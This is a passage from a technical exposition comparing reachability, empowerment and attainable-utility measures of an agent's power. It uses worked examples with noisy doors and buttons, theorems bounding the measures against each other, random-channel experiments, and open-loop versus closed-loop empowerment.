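1. A divergence is never negative, so the information is at most the average on the left, which is at most the largest divergence from q. This holds for every q and every set of frequencies, so the capacity is at most the radius.
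2. When the frequencies are the best possible ones, all the buttons in use have the same divergence from m, and no unused button has a larger one. Otherwise, the agent could transmit more by pressing the button with the larger divergence more often.
3. Set q = m. The average on the left is then the capacity, so the common divergence is the capacity too. The forecast m therefore has a worst case equal to the capacity, and the radius can't be larger.

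For example, on the panel with one bad button, the chance of the kitchen ranges from 0.5 to 1. The midpoint is 0.75, but the best forecast is an 80% chance of the kitchen. Certainty of the kitchen and even odds are both log2(1/0.8) = 0.322 bits from that forecast.

### What each measure ignores

If all rewards have the same average, sliding the set of achievable outcome distributions without turning or resizing it doesn't change attainable utility, because every width stays the same. For example, take the stalling and scrambling panels, which both malfunction 20% of the time. In a triangle with corners for kitchen, garden and staying put, the scrambling panel's set is a segment along the kitchen–garden side, from 90–10 odds to 10–90. The stalling panel's set is the same segment, moved a fifth of the way toward the staying-put corner. Both have an attainable utility of 0.633. But the move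 raises empowerment from 0.531 to 0.8 bits, because either the kitchen or the garden now has zero probability at each end of the segment.

Empowerment can depend on only some of the set's corners, whereas attainable utility depends on all of them because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, every corner is the best choice for some reward function. Their study of robots that practise skills before being given a task showed that choosing skills to maximise information generally misses some of the policies a later task might require. Except in special cases, the maximum uses no more skills than there are states. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions can have up to 4^10, or about a million, corners, but maximising information would use at most 10 of them.

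A third button can add nothing to empowerment and still be useful. Suppose the kitchen and garden buttons each work 90% of the time and otherwise lead to one of the other two places with equal probability. The agent can reach the cellar only by accident, with probability 0.05, and empowerment is 0.667 bits. Now add a button that leads to the cellar 30% of the time and to the kitchen or the garden 35% of the time each. Its divergence from the old centre is 0.467 bits, which is less than the old radius of 0.667 bits, so empowerment doesn't change. But an agent that wants to be in the cellar can now get there with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05.

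### When the measures have to agree

Suppose that one attainable set, K, lies entirely inside another, L. Then none of the three measures can rank L lower:

- *Reachability.* If a member of K gives an outcome positive probability, that same distribution is also in L, so the outcome counts for L.
- *Empowerment.* Whatever the forecast, the farthest member of L is at least as far away as the farthest member of K. The radius of L is therefore at least as large.
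- *Attainable utility.* For every reward function, the best member of L does at least as well as the best member of K. The average is then at least as high too, for any distribution of goals.

The argument also applies to the sum of success probabilities, and to individual power for a person who always follows the best policy, because both rise whenever the agent's best chance of reaching each goal rises.

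*On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) shows that one set lies inside another exactly when an agent with the larger set can imitate every button of the other agent by choosing at random among its own. An agent with perfect buttons can imitate a 10% slip by deliberately pressing the wrong button one time in ten. An agent with eight working doors can imitate an eight-place spinner by rolling an eight-sided die, but the spinner agent can't imitate the doors.

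Containment is also the only way for one state to be better for every goal. To see why, suppose that K contains a distribution p that L lacks. L has no dents, so a straight line (or a flat surface, with more outcomes) separates p from L. Let the reward increase at right angles to that line, toward p. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)R(s)>\max_{p'\in L}\sum_s p'(s)R(s)$$

and the agent with K does better on that goal. Rescaling the rewards to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the comparison. Attainable utility is therefore at least as high for every reward function if and only if the sets are nested. Nasser proves an equivalent theorem using a game in which a player sees a symbol, chooses an input to a noisy channel, and receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output. If we read the symbol as a goal, the player's best average payoff is attainable utility for a finite list of equally likely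 goals.

Two measures can rank a pair of states differently only if neither state's attainable set contains the other's. In that case, each state is better for some goals, and the ranking by attainable utility depends on how those goals are weighted.

Two sets of outcomes can be comparable even if neither contains the other, provided we can rename the outcomes. Doors to the kitchen and garden are not a subset of doors to the cellar, attic and balcony, but they become one if we rename the kitchen "cellar" and the garden "attic". Renaming doesn't change reachability or empowerment, and it doesn't change attainable utility if rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner and colleagues prove a related result for POWER that doesn't require such rewards. If one state's options contain a copy of another's after certain swaps of states, the state with more options has at least as much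 POWER under most ways of reassigning the rewards. Here "most" means that the state has more POWER than the other in at least as many reassignments as it has less.

When doors always work, the sets are a point, a side, a triangle and so on, and each fits inside all the larger ones after renaming. But a little noise pulls the corners of a set inward, and the set may then fail to contain even a much simpler one. In their discussion of future work, Turner and colleagues write that irregular randomness can make their similarity conditions hard to satisfy.

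### Orderings of noisy channels

Long before anyone applied channels to agents, communication theorists studied a similar question about when one noisy channel is better than another for every purpose. Claude Shannon proposed an answer in 1958. One channel contains another if someone can use the first to simulate the second by making random changes at both ends, with the sender and receiver sharing the same coin tosses. Nasser's *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) explains that any code for the contained channel then has a counterpart for the containing channel with the same length, number of messages and error rate. The containing channel's capacity is therefore at least as high.

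A narrower ordering, which Nasser traces to David Blackwell's work on statistical experiments in the 1950s, allows changes only at the output. The earlier stalling and scrambling panels are an example, because an observer who tosses a coin at every stall turns the stalling panel's record into the scrambling panel's. *Comparison of Noisy Channels and Reverse Data-Processing Theorems* (2018) notes that Shannon's ordering and this one both rest on simulating one channel with another, but Shannon's allows a much wider range of changes.

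Empowerment respects all these orderings, but attainable utility respects only the one based on changes at the input, which is containment of the attainable sets. The mystery tickets show the difference. An observer who sees which of the eight towns and villages the traveller reached can record only "sea" or "mountains", which turns the two tickets into two working doors. An observer who sees "sea" can record a random seaside town instead, which turns the doors back into the tickets. Each channel contains the other, so both have the same capacity, 1 bit. But with independent rewards, the attainable utility is 0.582 for the tickets and 0.667 for the doors.

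Relabelling an outcome changes only the observer's notes. For example, if a traveller ends up in the wrong village, recording it as "mountains" doesn't improve the trip.

### A reversal with two outcomes

The measures can disagree with only two buttons. On the first panel, the kitchen button always works and the garden button works half the time. On the second, both buttons work 80% of the time. A button that fails leads to the other room. The attainable probabilities of reaching the kitchen therefore range from 0.5 to 1 on the first panel and from 0.2 to 0.8 on the second, and neither range contains the other. An agent should choose the first panel if it prefers the kitchen and the second if it prefers the garden.

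Empowerment is 0.322 bits for the panel with the perfect button and 0.278 bits for the other panel. Attainable utility reverses the ranking, at 0.583 for the first and 0.600 for the second. The reversal doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. For two places with any independent and identically distributed rewards, the control surplus is the length of the stretch times half the average difference between two rewards. That length is 0.5 for the first panel and 0.6 for the second.

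### Two sure doors against three unreliable ones

Ji and colleagues give an example with more outcomes. From one state, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the other, it can aim at any of three targets, hitting the chosen one with probability 23/30 (about 77%) and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment. By symmetry, the second has

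$$\log_2 3-\left(\frac{23}{30}\log_2\frac{30}{23}+\frac{14}{60}\log_2\frac{60}{7}\right)\approx 0.568\ \text{bits}$$

Ji and colleagues also calculate how well the agent could adapt to a random reward function, and the three targets score higher on that measure. They use the example to show that their lower bound on adaptation, which rises with empowerment, doesn't rank states.

The ranking by reward depends on how the rewards are scaled. Ji and colleagues draw each target's reward from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of targets, so the variance is 2 for the two sure targets and 3 for the three unreliable ones. With the two sure targets, the agent gets the better of two rewards, which averages 0.798. With the three unreliable targets, it gets an average of 0.953, which is 0.65 (23/30 − 7/60) times the average best of three. If the variance is 1 in both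 cases, the averages are 0.564 and 0.550, and the two sure targets rank higher.

The scaling is justified in other settings. Suppose a modeller splits each state into two, and every policy divides its time evenly between the halves. If the variance stays fixed, the rewards of the two halves partly cancel, so the agent seems to have less at stake even though the world has not changed. Doubling the variance of each half removes this effect. The same scaling would make a mystery ticket to four towns worth as much as a door to one place.

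But a third target is a new place, not a finer description of the first two. An agent choosing between the two states also has one reward function covering all the targets, so the targets' rewards should have the same variance whichever state they belong to. With independent uniform rewards, attainable utility is 0.667 for the two sure targets and 0.6625 for the three unreliable ones, the same order as empowerment. Ji and colleagues are right that the measures can disagree, but they disagree on this pair of states only because the rewards are larger in one case than in the other.

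Slightly better doors give a reversal without any change of scale. Let each of three doors work with probability r, with errors split evenly between the other two places. The attainable utility is

$$\frac{3(1+r)}{8}$$

and the empowerment is log2 3 − h(r) − (1 − r) bits, where h is the binary entropy. The last term is there because each error could lead to either of two places. Two sure doors have 1 bit and an attainable utility of 0.667.

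| How often each of the three doors works | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Empowerment favours | Attainable utility favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.585 | 0.750 | three doors | three doors |
| 95% | 1.249 | 0.731 | three doors | three doors |
| 90% | 1.016 | 0.713 | three doors | three doors |
| 85% | 0.825 | 0.694 | two sure doors | three doors |
| 80% | 0.663 | 0.675 | two sure doors | three doors |
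| 76.7% (Ji and colleagues) | 0.568 | 0.6625 | two sure doors | two sure doors |
| 70% | 0.404 | 0.638 | two sure doors | two sure doors |

The measures disagree for reliabilities between 7/9, or about 78%, and about 90%. Plain reachability favours the three doors in every row.

### Who gains from the third door

Suppose the two sure doors lead to the kitchen and the garden, and the three 85% doors lead to the kitchen, the garden and the cellar. The cellar is the best place for a third of all goals. For these goals, the three doors are worth 0.194 more on average than the two sure doors. For the other two thirds, the sure doors already lead to the best place, and the three doors are worth 0.056 less on average because they sometimes lead elsewhere. Averaged over all goals, the three doors are worth 0.027 more.

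Only about 31% of goals favour the three doors. The figure is a little under a third because a cellar that is barely the best place isn't worth the risk of an error. As in the detour example of Turner and colleagues, a few large gains outweigh many small losses. Simply counting the goals that favour each state would put the two sure doors well ahead. Empowerment also ranks the two sure doors higher, but for a different reason, since its formula includes no goals. It ranks the three doors lower because errors occur 15% of the time, and each could be mistaken for the intended result of another door.

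That reason no longer applies if the failures are visible. Suppose the three doors jam 15% of the time, leaving the agent where it was, and otherwise work. Empowerment is 0.85 × log2 3 = 1.347 bits, and attainable utility is 0.713 if the agent's starting place has a random reward like any other. Both measures now rank the three doors above the two sure ones. They still disagree when the doors work between about 63% and 67% of the time, but there it is empowerment that ranks the three doors higher and attainable utility that ranks the two higher.

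The distribution of rewards matters too. The three doors' set is a triangle, and noise scales both the triangle and the control surplus by (3r − 1)/2. Without noise, the surplus for three doors is 1.5 times the surplus for two whenever rewards are independent and symmetrically distributed about their average. The threshold is therefore 7/9 for uniform rewards, normal rewards and any others with this symmetry.

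Lopsided distributions move it:

- If nearly every place is worth 0 and a rare one is worth 1, a third door adds almost as much as each of the first two. The threshold falls to about 2/3, and the three targets of Ji and colleagues win after all.
- If nearly every place is worth 1 and a rare one is worth 0, two sure doors are almost always enough to avoid the bad place. The threshold rises toward 100%. With doors that work 95% of the time, attainable utility then favours the two sure doors while empowerment favours the three.

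So an agent should usually accept some unreliability in return for more options if it is searching for something rare, but usually not if it is avoiding something rare. Empowerment ranks the states the same way in both cases.

### Three exits and three different choices

With one more exit, all three measures can rank the exits differently. Suppose an agent must leave a building by one of three exits. The first leads to a room with two doors that always work, the second to a room with three doors that each work 85% of the time, and the third to a spinner that sends the agent to one of eight places at random. Rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

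| Exit | Reachability (states) | Empowerment (bits) | Attainable utility | Control surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sure doors | 2 | **1.000** | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| Three doors that work 85% of the time | 3 | 0.825 | **0.694** | **0.194** |
| Spinner with eight places | **8** | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Reachability ranks the spinner highest, empowerment ranks the two sure doors highest, and attainable utility ranks the three unreliable doors highest. Reachability and empowerment rank the exits in opposite orders. The three top choices stay the same if the unreliable doors work anywhere from 78% to 89% of the time and the spinner has at least four places, so the example doesn't need finely tuned numbers.

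No attainable set here contains another, even after renaming. The spinner's set is a single point, so it can't contain either room's set. Neither room's set contains that point, because the spinner gives positive probability to more places than either room has doors. The two sure doors reach corners that the three unreliable doors can't, so the unreliable doors' set doesn't contain theirs. The set for the three unreliable doors is a triangle, which can't fit inside the line segment for the two sure doors.

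The spinner is the best exit for an agent that cares only about one of the five places that no door leads to, because it gives the agent a 1 in 8 chance of getting there and the other exits give it none. The agent still has no control over the result. Choosing between the other two exits is harder because it depends on what the agent is likely to want. If it will only ever want the kitchen or the garden, and the two sure doors lead there, it should take those doors. If it may want the cellar just as much, the three unreliable doors are better on average, even though they have less empowerment.

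## Bounds between the measures and tests on random channels

The building with three exits shows that the measures can rank states differently. Several theorems limit how far apart the measures can be, even when actions are noisy, so knowing one narrows the possible values of another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used thousands of randomly generated states to test how often the measures disagree within those limits.

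### What state counts guarantee

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that counts of reachable states give lower and upper bounds on attainable utility. Suppose an agent acts once and stays in the state it reaches. If it can reach n states with certainty, it can choose the best of them, so its attainable utility is at least the average value of the best of n random rewards. If it can reach m states with probability above zero, it can't do better than always reaching the best of them, so its attainable utility is at most the average value of the best of m random rewards. When it can't reach any state with certainty, the lower bound is the average reward, which is 1/2 for uniform rewards.

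| Situation | Certain states | Possible states | Range the counts allow | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 working doors | 16 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| One perfect button, one that works half the time | 1 | 2 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.583 |
| Two buttons, slip probability 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Two mystery tickets, four destinations each | 0 | 8 | 0.500 to 0.889 | 0.582 |
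| Spinner with 16 places | 0 | 16 | 0.500 to 0.941 | 0.500 |

Empowerment is similarly bounded between log2 n bits (if n is at least 1) and log2 m bits. Without noise, n equals m, so the two bounds are equal. But if every action can slip, n is 0 however rare the slips are, and the counts then give no guarantee beyond the average reward.

Turner also conjectures a floor for agents that act over many steps:

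$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\ \ge\ (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[X]+w\,\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n_t \text{ draws of } X],\qquad w=(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$$

Here X is the random reward of a state, and n_t is the number of states the agent can reach with certainty after exactly t steps and at no other time. The weight w is the share of POWER that comes from step t. The idea is that the agent gets the best available reward at step t and an average reward at other steps. This is harder to prove than it sounds, because a good reward now can force a bad one later. In one of Turner's examples, an agent that visits the better of two states first must visit the worse one next.

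This conjecture allows random dynamics, but it does not count a state that the agent reaches 99% of the time. A companion conjecture replaces n_t with 2 to the power of the t-step empowerment, and Turner restricts it to deterministic environments. The two mystery tickets show why the restriction is necessary. They have 1 bit of empowerment, so for a short-sighted agent (γ near 0) the formula would guarantee an attainable utility of almost 0.667. The true value is 0.582 at every discount rate, so the guarantee is too high whenever γ is below about 0.51. With more destinations per ticket, the formula also fails at higher values of γ.

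### A guaranteed reward for each bit

Ji and colleagues prove a bound from information to reward that does survive noise, as long as the number of states is finite:

$$J\ \ge\ \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c=\max_{x>0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}}\approx 0.80$$

J is the expected reward of the agent's best skill for a randomly drawn goal, averaged over goals. A skill can be a whole policy, but in the one-step examples it is a button. I is the information that the choice of skill carries about the outcome. The bound holds for any set of skills and any frequencies of use, so it also holds for those that maximize I, in which case I equals empowerment. The formula uses natural logarithms, and the constant is about 0.50 units of reward per nat, or 0.34 per bit.

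The theorem assumes that each state's reward is an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance equal to one over the state's share in a reference distribution. If all N states have equal shares, the variance is N. Because the mean is zero, an agent without control averages zero, so J is the surplus due to control. With 100 states of equal share, the standard deviation of each reward is 10 units, so the constant of 0.34 units per bit is only 0.034 standard deviations per bit.

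The proof compares each button's distribution over outcomes with the overall distribution when the agent uses all its buttons. Let u be the difference between the two, with each state's entry divided by the square root of that state's reference share, and let ‖u‖ be the length of u.

1. *Different distributions bring reward.* For any goal, the best button does at least as well as the button under study, and at least as well as the mixture of all buttons. Both of these average zero across goals, so the better of them averages half the typical gap between them. The gap is normal with standard deviation ‖u‖, which gives J ≥ ‖u‖/√(2π). Since this holds for every button, it also holds for the root-mean-square length.
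2. *Information requires different distributions.* If every button's distribution is close to the mixture, the outcome can't reveal much about the button. Ji and colleagues show that I is at most c times the root-mean-square length of u, using the fact that ln(1+x) never exceeds c√x.

Dividing the inequality in step 2 by c and substituting it into step 1 gives the theorem.

Ji and colleagues tested the bound in a small world where left, right, up and down lead from a central state to four permanent ones. They varied the actions' "commitment", which is how much more probability an action gives its target than an even spread would. With little commitment, the true reward was far above the guaranteed minimum, and the bound tightened as commitment grew. The table shows the calculation for the four targets alone, with misses split evenly among the other three targets.

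| Chance of hitting the chosen target | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed reward | True average reward | Guarantee as share of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.000 | 0.687 | 2.059 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.373 | 0.472 | 1.784 | 26% |
| 70% | 0.643 | 0.221 | 1.235 | 18% |
| 40% | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.412 | 7% |

The bound loosens because weak control reduces information more than reward, as it did with the slipping buttons. It also loosens when there are more targets, as Ji and colleagues found in a second experiment where actions always worked. The formula guarantees 43% of the true reward for two targets and 19% for sixteen.

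The radius theorem gives a limit in the other direction, because it places every distribution the agent can produce within 𝔈 bits of the central forecast. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected rewards of two distributions that close differ by at most 0.59√𝔈. When all rewards have the same average, the control surplus therefore can't exceed 0.59√𝔈. At a slip probability of 0.4, this bound is 0.100, and the true surplus is 0.033. So an agent with almost no empowerment has little control surplus, though it may have more than its fraction of a bit suggests.

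### Why the guarantee does not rank states

One state can have a higher guaranteed minimum than another but a lower true average. When all three places have the same reward variance of 3, as in the theorem, the two sure doors have a guaranteed minimum of 0.344 and a true average of 0.977. The three doors that work 85% of the time have a guaranteed minimum of 0.284 and a true average of 1.136.

The guarantee weakens further when goals depend more on some differences between outcomes than on others. Ji and colleagues show that it is then multiplied by √λ, where λ is the smallest variance of the scaled rewards in any direction. If there is even one difference that no goal depends on, λ and the guarantee are both zero. For the sixteen broom cupboards, the true surplus is also zero.

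An agent can still have control when the guarantee is zero. For the traveller who cares only about sea or mountains, λ is zero, yet the mystery tickets are as good as two working doors. The first step of the proof still guarantees half of the true value, because it uses the variance of rewards only in the directions that the agent controls. The guarantee falls to zero only when we replace that variance with the smallest variance in any direction.

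Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which indifference to some outcomes leads an assistant to choose badly. A person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. The assistant can either unlock the rooms or keep them locked and activate a board of seven switches that matter to nobody. With the switches, the person has eight distinguishable options at every step (seven flips or waiting), which gives 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. With the rooms, the person can enter any of the four at any of three times or not at all, which gives only 13 possible paths, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the person would never get into a room.

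In continuous worlds, the bound fails even for goals whose reward depends on every location. Ji and colleagues imagine skills that all end within a tiny region, at different points. A thousand buttons that each move the agent to a different spot within the same centimetre would give it about 10 bits of empowerment, but a reward that changes smoothly with position would be nearly the same at every spot. If the landing spot were uncertain by a centimetre or more, most of those bits would disappear. Empowerment in effect measures distance relative to the noise, which may be unrelated to the distances over which a goal's reward changes.

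### From attaining goals to revealing them

Individual power, which combines the success probabilities for a list of goals, gives a more direct link between goals and information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect it to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. Imagine an observer who doesn't know which of N goals a person is pursuing and considers them all equally likely. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. It satisfies

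$$B\ \le\ \text{goal revelation}\ \le\ \text{information from the person's actions}\ \le\ \mathfrak{E}$$

where the floor B depends only on individual power and N.

The upper limits hold because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Events therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey, and empowerment is the most that any pattern of actions could convey. (Over several steps, the person may react to what happens, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later states.)

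The lower bound comes from Fano's inequality. Suppose there are two goals, the person attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time, and no outcome satisfies both. The observer guesses that the person wanted whatever they got, and is wrong at most 10% of the time. To make the observer certain of the goal, a helper could first report whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(0.1) = 0.469 bits on average. If the guess was wrong, the helper would also have to name one of the other N − 1 goals, which takes up to log2(N − 1) bits, or zero bits when there are only two goals. The observer started with 1 bit of uncertainty and has at most 0.469 bits left, so the outcome revealed at least 0.531 bits.

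In general, if e is one minus the average success probability, then

$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

as long as the average success probability is at least 1/N, the rate of a blind guess. Below that rate, B is zero. This is the floor for ζ = 1. A higher exponent lowers it, because individual power then understates the success probabilities. With ζ = 2, a success rate of 90% enters the formula as 81%, and the floor drops from 0.531 to 0.299 bits.

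For a single step, individual power also limits empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the goals are the individual outcomes and the person always takes the best action, empowerment is at most log2 Z bits, where Z is the sum of the success probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each outcome a probability proportional to its success probability. No button makes an outcome more likely than its success probability, which is Z times the forecast. Every button is therefore within log2 Z bits of the forecast, and by the radius theorem empowerment can't be larger than that. The mystery tickets reach this bound, with Z = 2 and an empowerment of 1 bit. For two buttons with a 10% slip, the bound is log2 1.8 = 0.848 bits and empowerment is 0.531 bits. In an earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham conjecture similar inequalities for several steps.

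### The swapped interface

The chain guarantees that a person who attains their goals also reveals them, but a person can reveal their goals without attaining them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with their earlier interface, which has two goals, a 90% success rate and recognisable failures. They swap the results, so that pursuing either goal leads to the other. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits about the goal, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal from the outcome. But the success probability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

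Exchanging the buttons leaves empowerment, reachability and attainable utility unchanged, because all three depend on the attainable set, and the agent can still produce the same distributions. An agent that knows about the exchange presses the other button. An agent that keeps pressing the old one gets the worse place nine times out of ten. With uniform rewards, it averages 0.35 instead of 0.65, which is a control surplus of −0.15 instead of 0.15.

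Whether this person has lost power depends on whether power includes knowing what to do. In a similar example from Turner, some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win. Turner therefore replaces the best policy for each goal with the one the agent would actually find. In one example, an agent can reach five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single action among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent's power is 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 0.833 if it knows how to reach all five.

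Heitzig and Potham's capabilities already use a model of how the person behaves, so they can detect the exchange, but they are only as accurate as that model. If the person will soon notice the exchange, the drop to zero exaggerates the loss, and the unchanged empowerment is a better guide to what the person can do next week.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already encountered a version of the problem in assistive interfaces, where shuffling the key bindings doesn't change how much the keys affect the next state. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people's commands are noisier when an interface is unintuitive, so they added a term to the objective that favours consistent commands.

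Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on goal revelation that one can estimate from records of use. The bound is the divergence between how often people attain the goal they pursue and how often they would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. It is 0.654 bits on the working interface, where these rates are 90% and 45%, and 0.862 bits on the swapped interface, where they are 0% and 45%. Because the bound is higher on the interface where people never attain their goal, anyone using it to measure control also has to check that people succeed more often than chance.

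### Fifty thousand random states

The examples so far are hand-picked. To compare the measures on states that nobody designed, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person takes one of 8 actions, which leads to one of 5 outcomes. The five probabilities for each action are drawn at random, with every possible set equally likely. Each outcome counts as a goal, and for each goal the person takes the action most likely to reach it.

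Plain reachability can't distinguish between the 50,000 states. Every action gives every outcome a nonzero probability, so the count of reachable outcomes is 5 in all of them. Counting only outcomes that an action can guarantee gives 0 in every state.

The chain of bounds held in every state. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, which corresponds to a success rate of about 47%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. The observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of these, 1.687 remain because of noise and another 0.138 because two goals sometimes share the same best action.

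Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how the measures rank the 50 states of each environment. Kendall's τ is the share of state pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Pair compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in opposite orders | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 12% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 19% | 41.8% |
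| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | 21% | not reported |

The comparison between empowerment and the floor matters most for the three measures because it also compares how empowerment and attainable utility rank states. In this experiment, the floor rises with the average success probability, which is the attainable utility for goals that reward one outcome with 1 and the others with 0. Empowerment and attainable utility therefore ranked about one in five pairs of states in opposite orders.

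Two measures would agree on the best of 50 states 2% of the time by chance, so agreement rates of 57.8% and 41.8% are far above chance. When the measures disagreed, the state that one ranked highest was usually near the top on the other, so an agent that used the wrong measure would rarely have chosen a bad state. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

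Goal revelation and the floor agreed more closely when most actions strongly favoured one or two outcomes (τ = 0.715) than when actions spread their probability more evenly (τ = 0.569). τ also fell from 0.693 with 3 outcomes and 4 actions to 0.556 with 8 outcomes and 12 actions.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their design favours agreement because it leaves out swapped buttons and outcomes that matter to nobody, either of which they say could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Other features of the design probably reduce agreement. All 50 states in an environment are generated by the same random procedure, so many have similar scores and small differences decide their order. A choice between a room with working doors and a spinner would be much easier, and empowerment and attainable utility would both get it right. The experiment also stops after one action, so a person whose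 action fails cannot see what happened and try again.

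## Noise the agent can see and correct

An agent that acts more than once can look at what has happened before it acts again. Attainable utility is defined for an agent that does this, using a policy that chooses each action according to the current state. In the original form of empowerment, the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance, such as "left, left, up", and follows it whatever happens along the way. This difference alone can make the two measures disagree over several steps.

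Scripts remain common. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most work on empowerment had used only the open-loop form, and *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) still describes the standard controllers as open-loop. Scripts are convenient because each one can count as a single large action, so the ordinary formula for channel capacity applies.

### A coin before the choice

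Suppose a machine tosses a coin after the agent has started but before the agent presses a button. On heads, button 1 leads to the kitchen and button 2 to the garden. On tails, the destinations are swapped. The agent presses one button and stays where it ends up. The machine then puts the coin away, so the outcome is just the agent's location.

A script can only specify which button to press. Each button leads to the kitchen half the time, so the choice of script carries no information about where the agent ends up, and open-loop empowerment is 0 bits.

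If the agent sees the coin before pressing, it can follow a policy such as "button 1 on heads, button 2 on tails", which always leads to the kitchen. The opposite policy always leads to the garden. The agent can therefore choose its room with certainty, as it could with two working doors, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit and attainable utility is 0.667.

If the agent never sees the coin, no policy does better than a script. Both kinds of empowerment are then 0 bits, and attainable utility is 0.5. Reachability is 2 whether or not the agent sees the coin.

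An agent that misreads the coin with probability e scores in between. It goes to the wrong place exactly when it misreads, so here it scores the same as an agent whose two buttons slip with probability e.

Restricting an agent to scripts lowers its attainable utility too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which going down earns 20 for certain, while going up leads at random to one of two states. In each state, one move earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but the move that earns 30 is different in each. A script that starts by going up averages 15, so the best script goes down. An agent that sees which state it has reached before choosing its second move can go up and earn 30 every time.

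### A bridge that punishes scripts

This difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose an agent can stay on the near bank of a river, where there are two doors, or cross a bridge to seven doors. All the doors always work. At each plank of the bridge, a gust comes from the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent falls into the water unless it leans against the gust. The agent feels each gust in time to lean.

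An agent that reacts to each gust can reach any of the seven doors or the water with certainty, which gives it eight outcomes. An agent following a script must guess each gust in advance, so it survives k planks with probability 1/2^k. Failures are visible because the agent ends up in the water, so open-loop empowerment is log2 7 bits times the chance of survival. The table assumes independent uniform rewards for every outcome, including the water.

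| Planks | Empowerment, scripts | Empowerment, reacting | Attainable utility, scripts | Attainable utility, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.404 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 3 | 0.594 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 3 | 0.547 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 3 | 0.512 | 0.889 |

The near bank has an empowerment of 1 bit and an attainable utility of 0.667. With two or more planks, open-loop empowerment is higher for the near bank, while ordinary attainable utility is higher for the bridge. They disagree only because open-loop empowerment fixes the agent's actions in advance, while ordinary attainable utility lets the agent react to what it sees. If both measures fix the actions in advance, both are higher for the near bank, and if both allow reactions, both are higher for the bridge.

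### Choosing among policies

The closed-loop empowerment in these examples is the capacity of a channel whose input is a policy and whose output is the final state. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, built learning algorithms on this idea. Each policy, which they call an option, includes a rule for when to stop. The agent learns options that end in different states, while a second model predicts from the final state which option the agent followed. More accurate predictions indicate more distinct options and raise the score.

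Researchers designed a "dangerous" grid world to show why scripts are a poor basis for measuring control. In it, a narrow corridor leads to an open area laid out like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on squares of one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a far corner, where it is stuck for a long time. Even a safe move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was, so the moves in a script soon stop matching the colour of the agent's square.

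Gregor and colleagues calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for scripts of one to six steps. It was low in the square and fell as the scripts got longer, so an agent seeking open-loop empowerment would prefer to stay in the corridor. An agent that reacts to what it sees can cross the square safely, and the number of places it can choose among grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps.

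They also trained agents in ordinary grid worlds where a random push followed every step. Converted to an effective number of states, the scores were:

| World | Steps | Script agent | Reacting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 × 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, 15 × 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These scores come from trained agents rather than exact calculations of capacity, so some of the gap may reflect how well each agent learned. But the tenfold gap in the largest world is hard to attribute to training differences alone, particularly since the exact calculations for the dangerous grid show a gap in the same direction.

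### Directed information

Another approach keeps individual actions as the input but measures information differently. Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish an agent that affects the world from one that reacts to it. If an agent always uses the coin to get to the kitchen, its button matches the coin every time. Its actions and observations then share 1 bit of mutual information, but all of it flows from the coin to the button.

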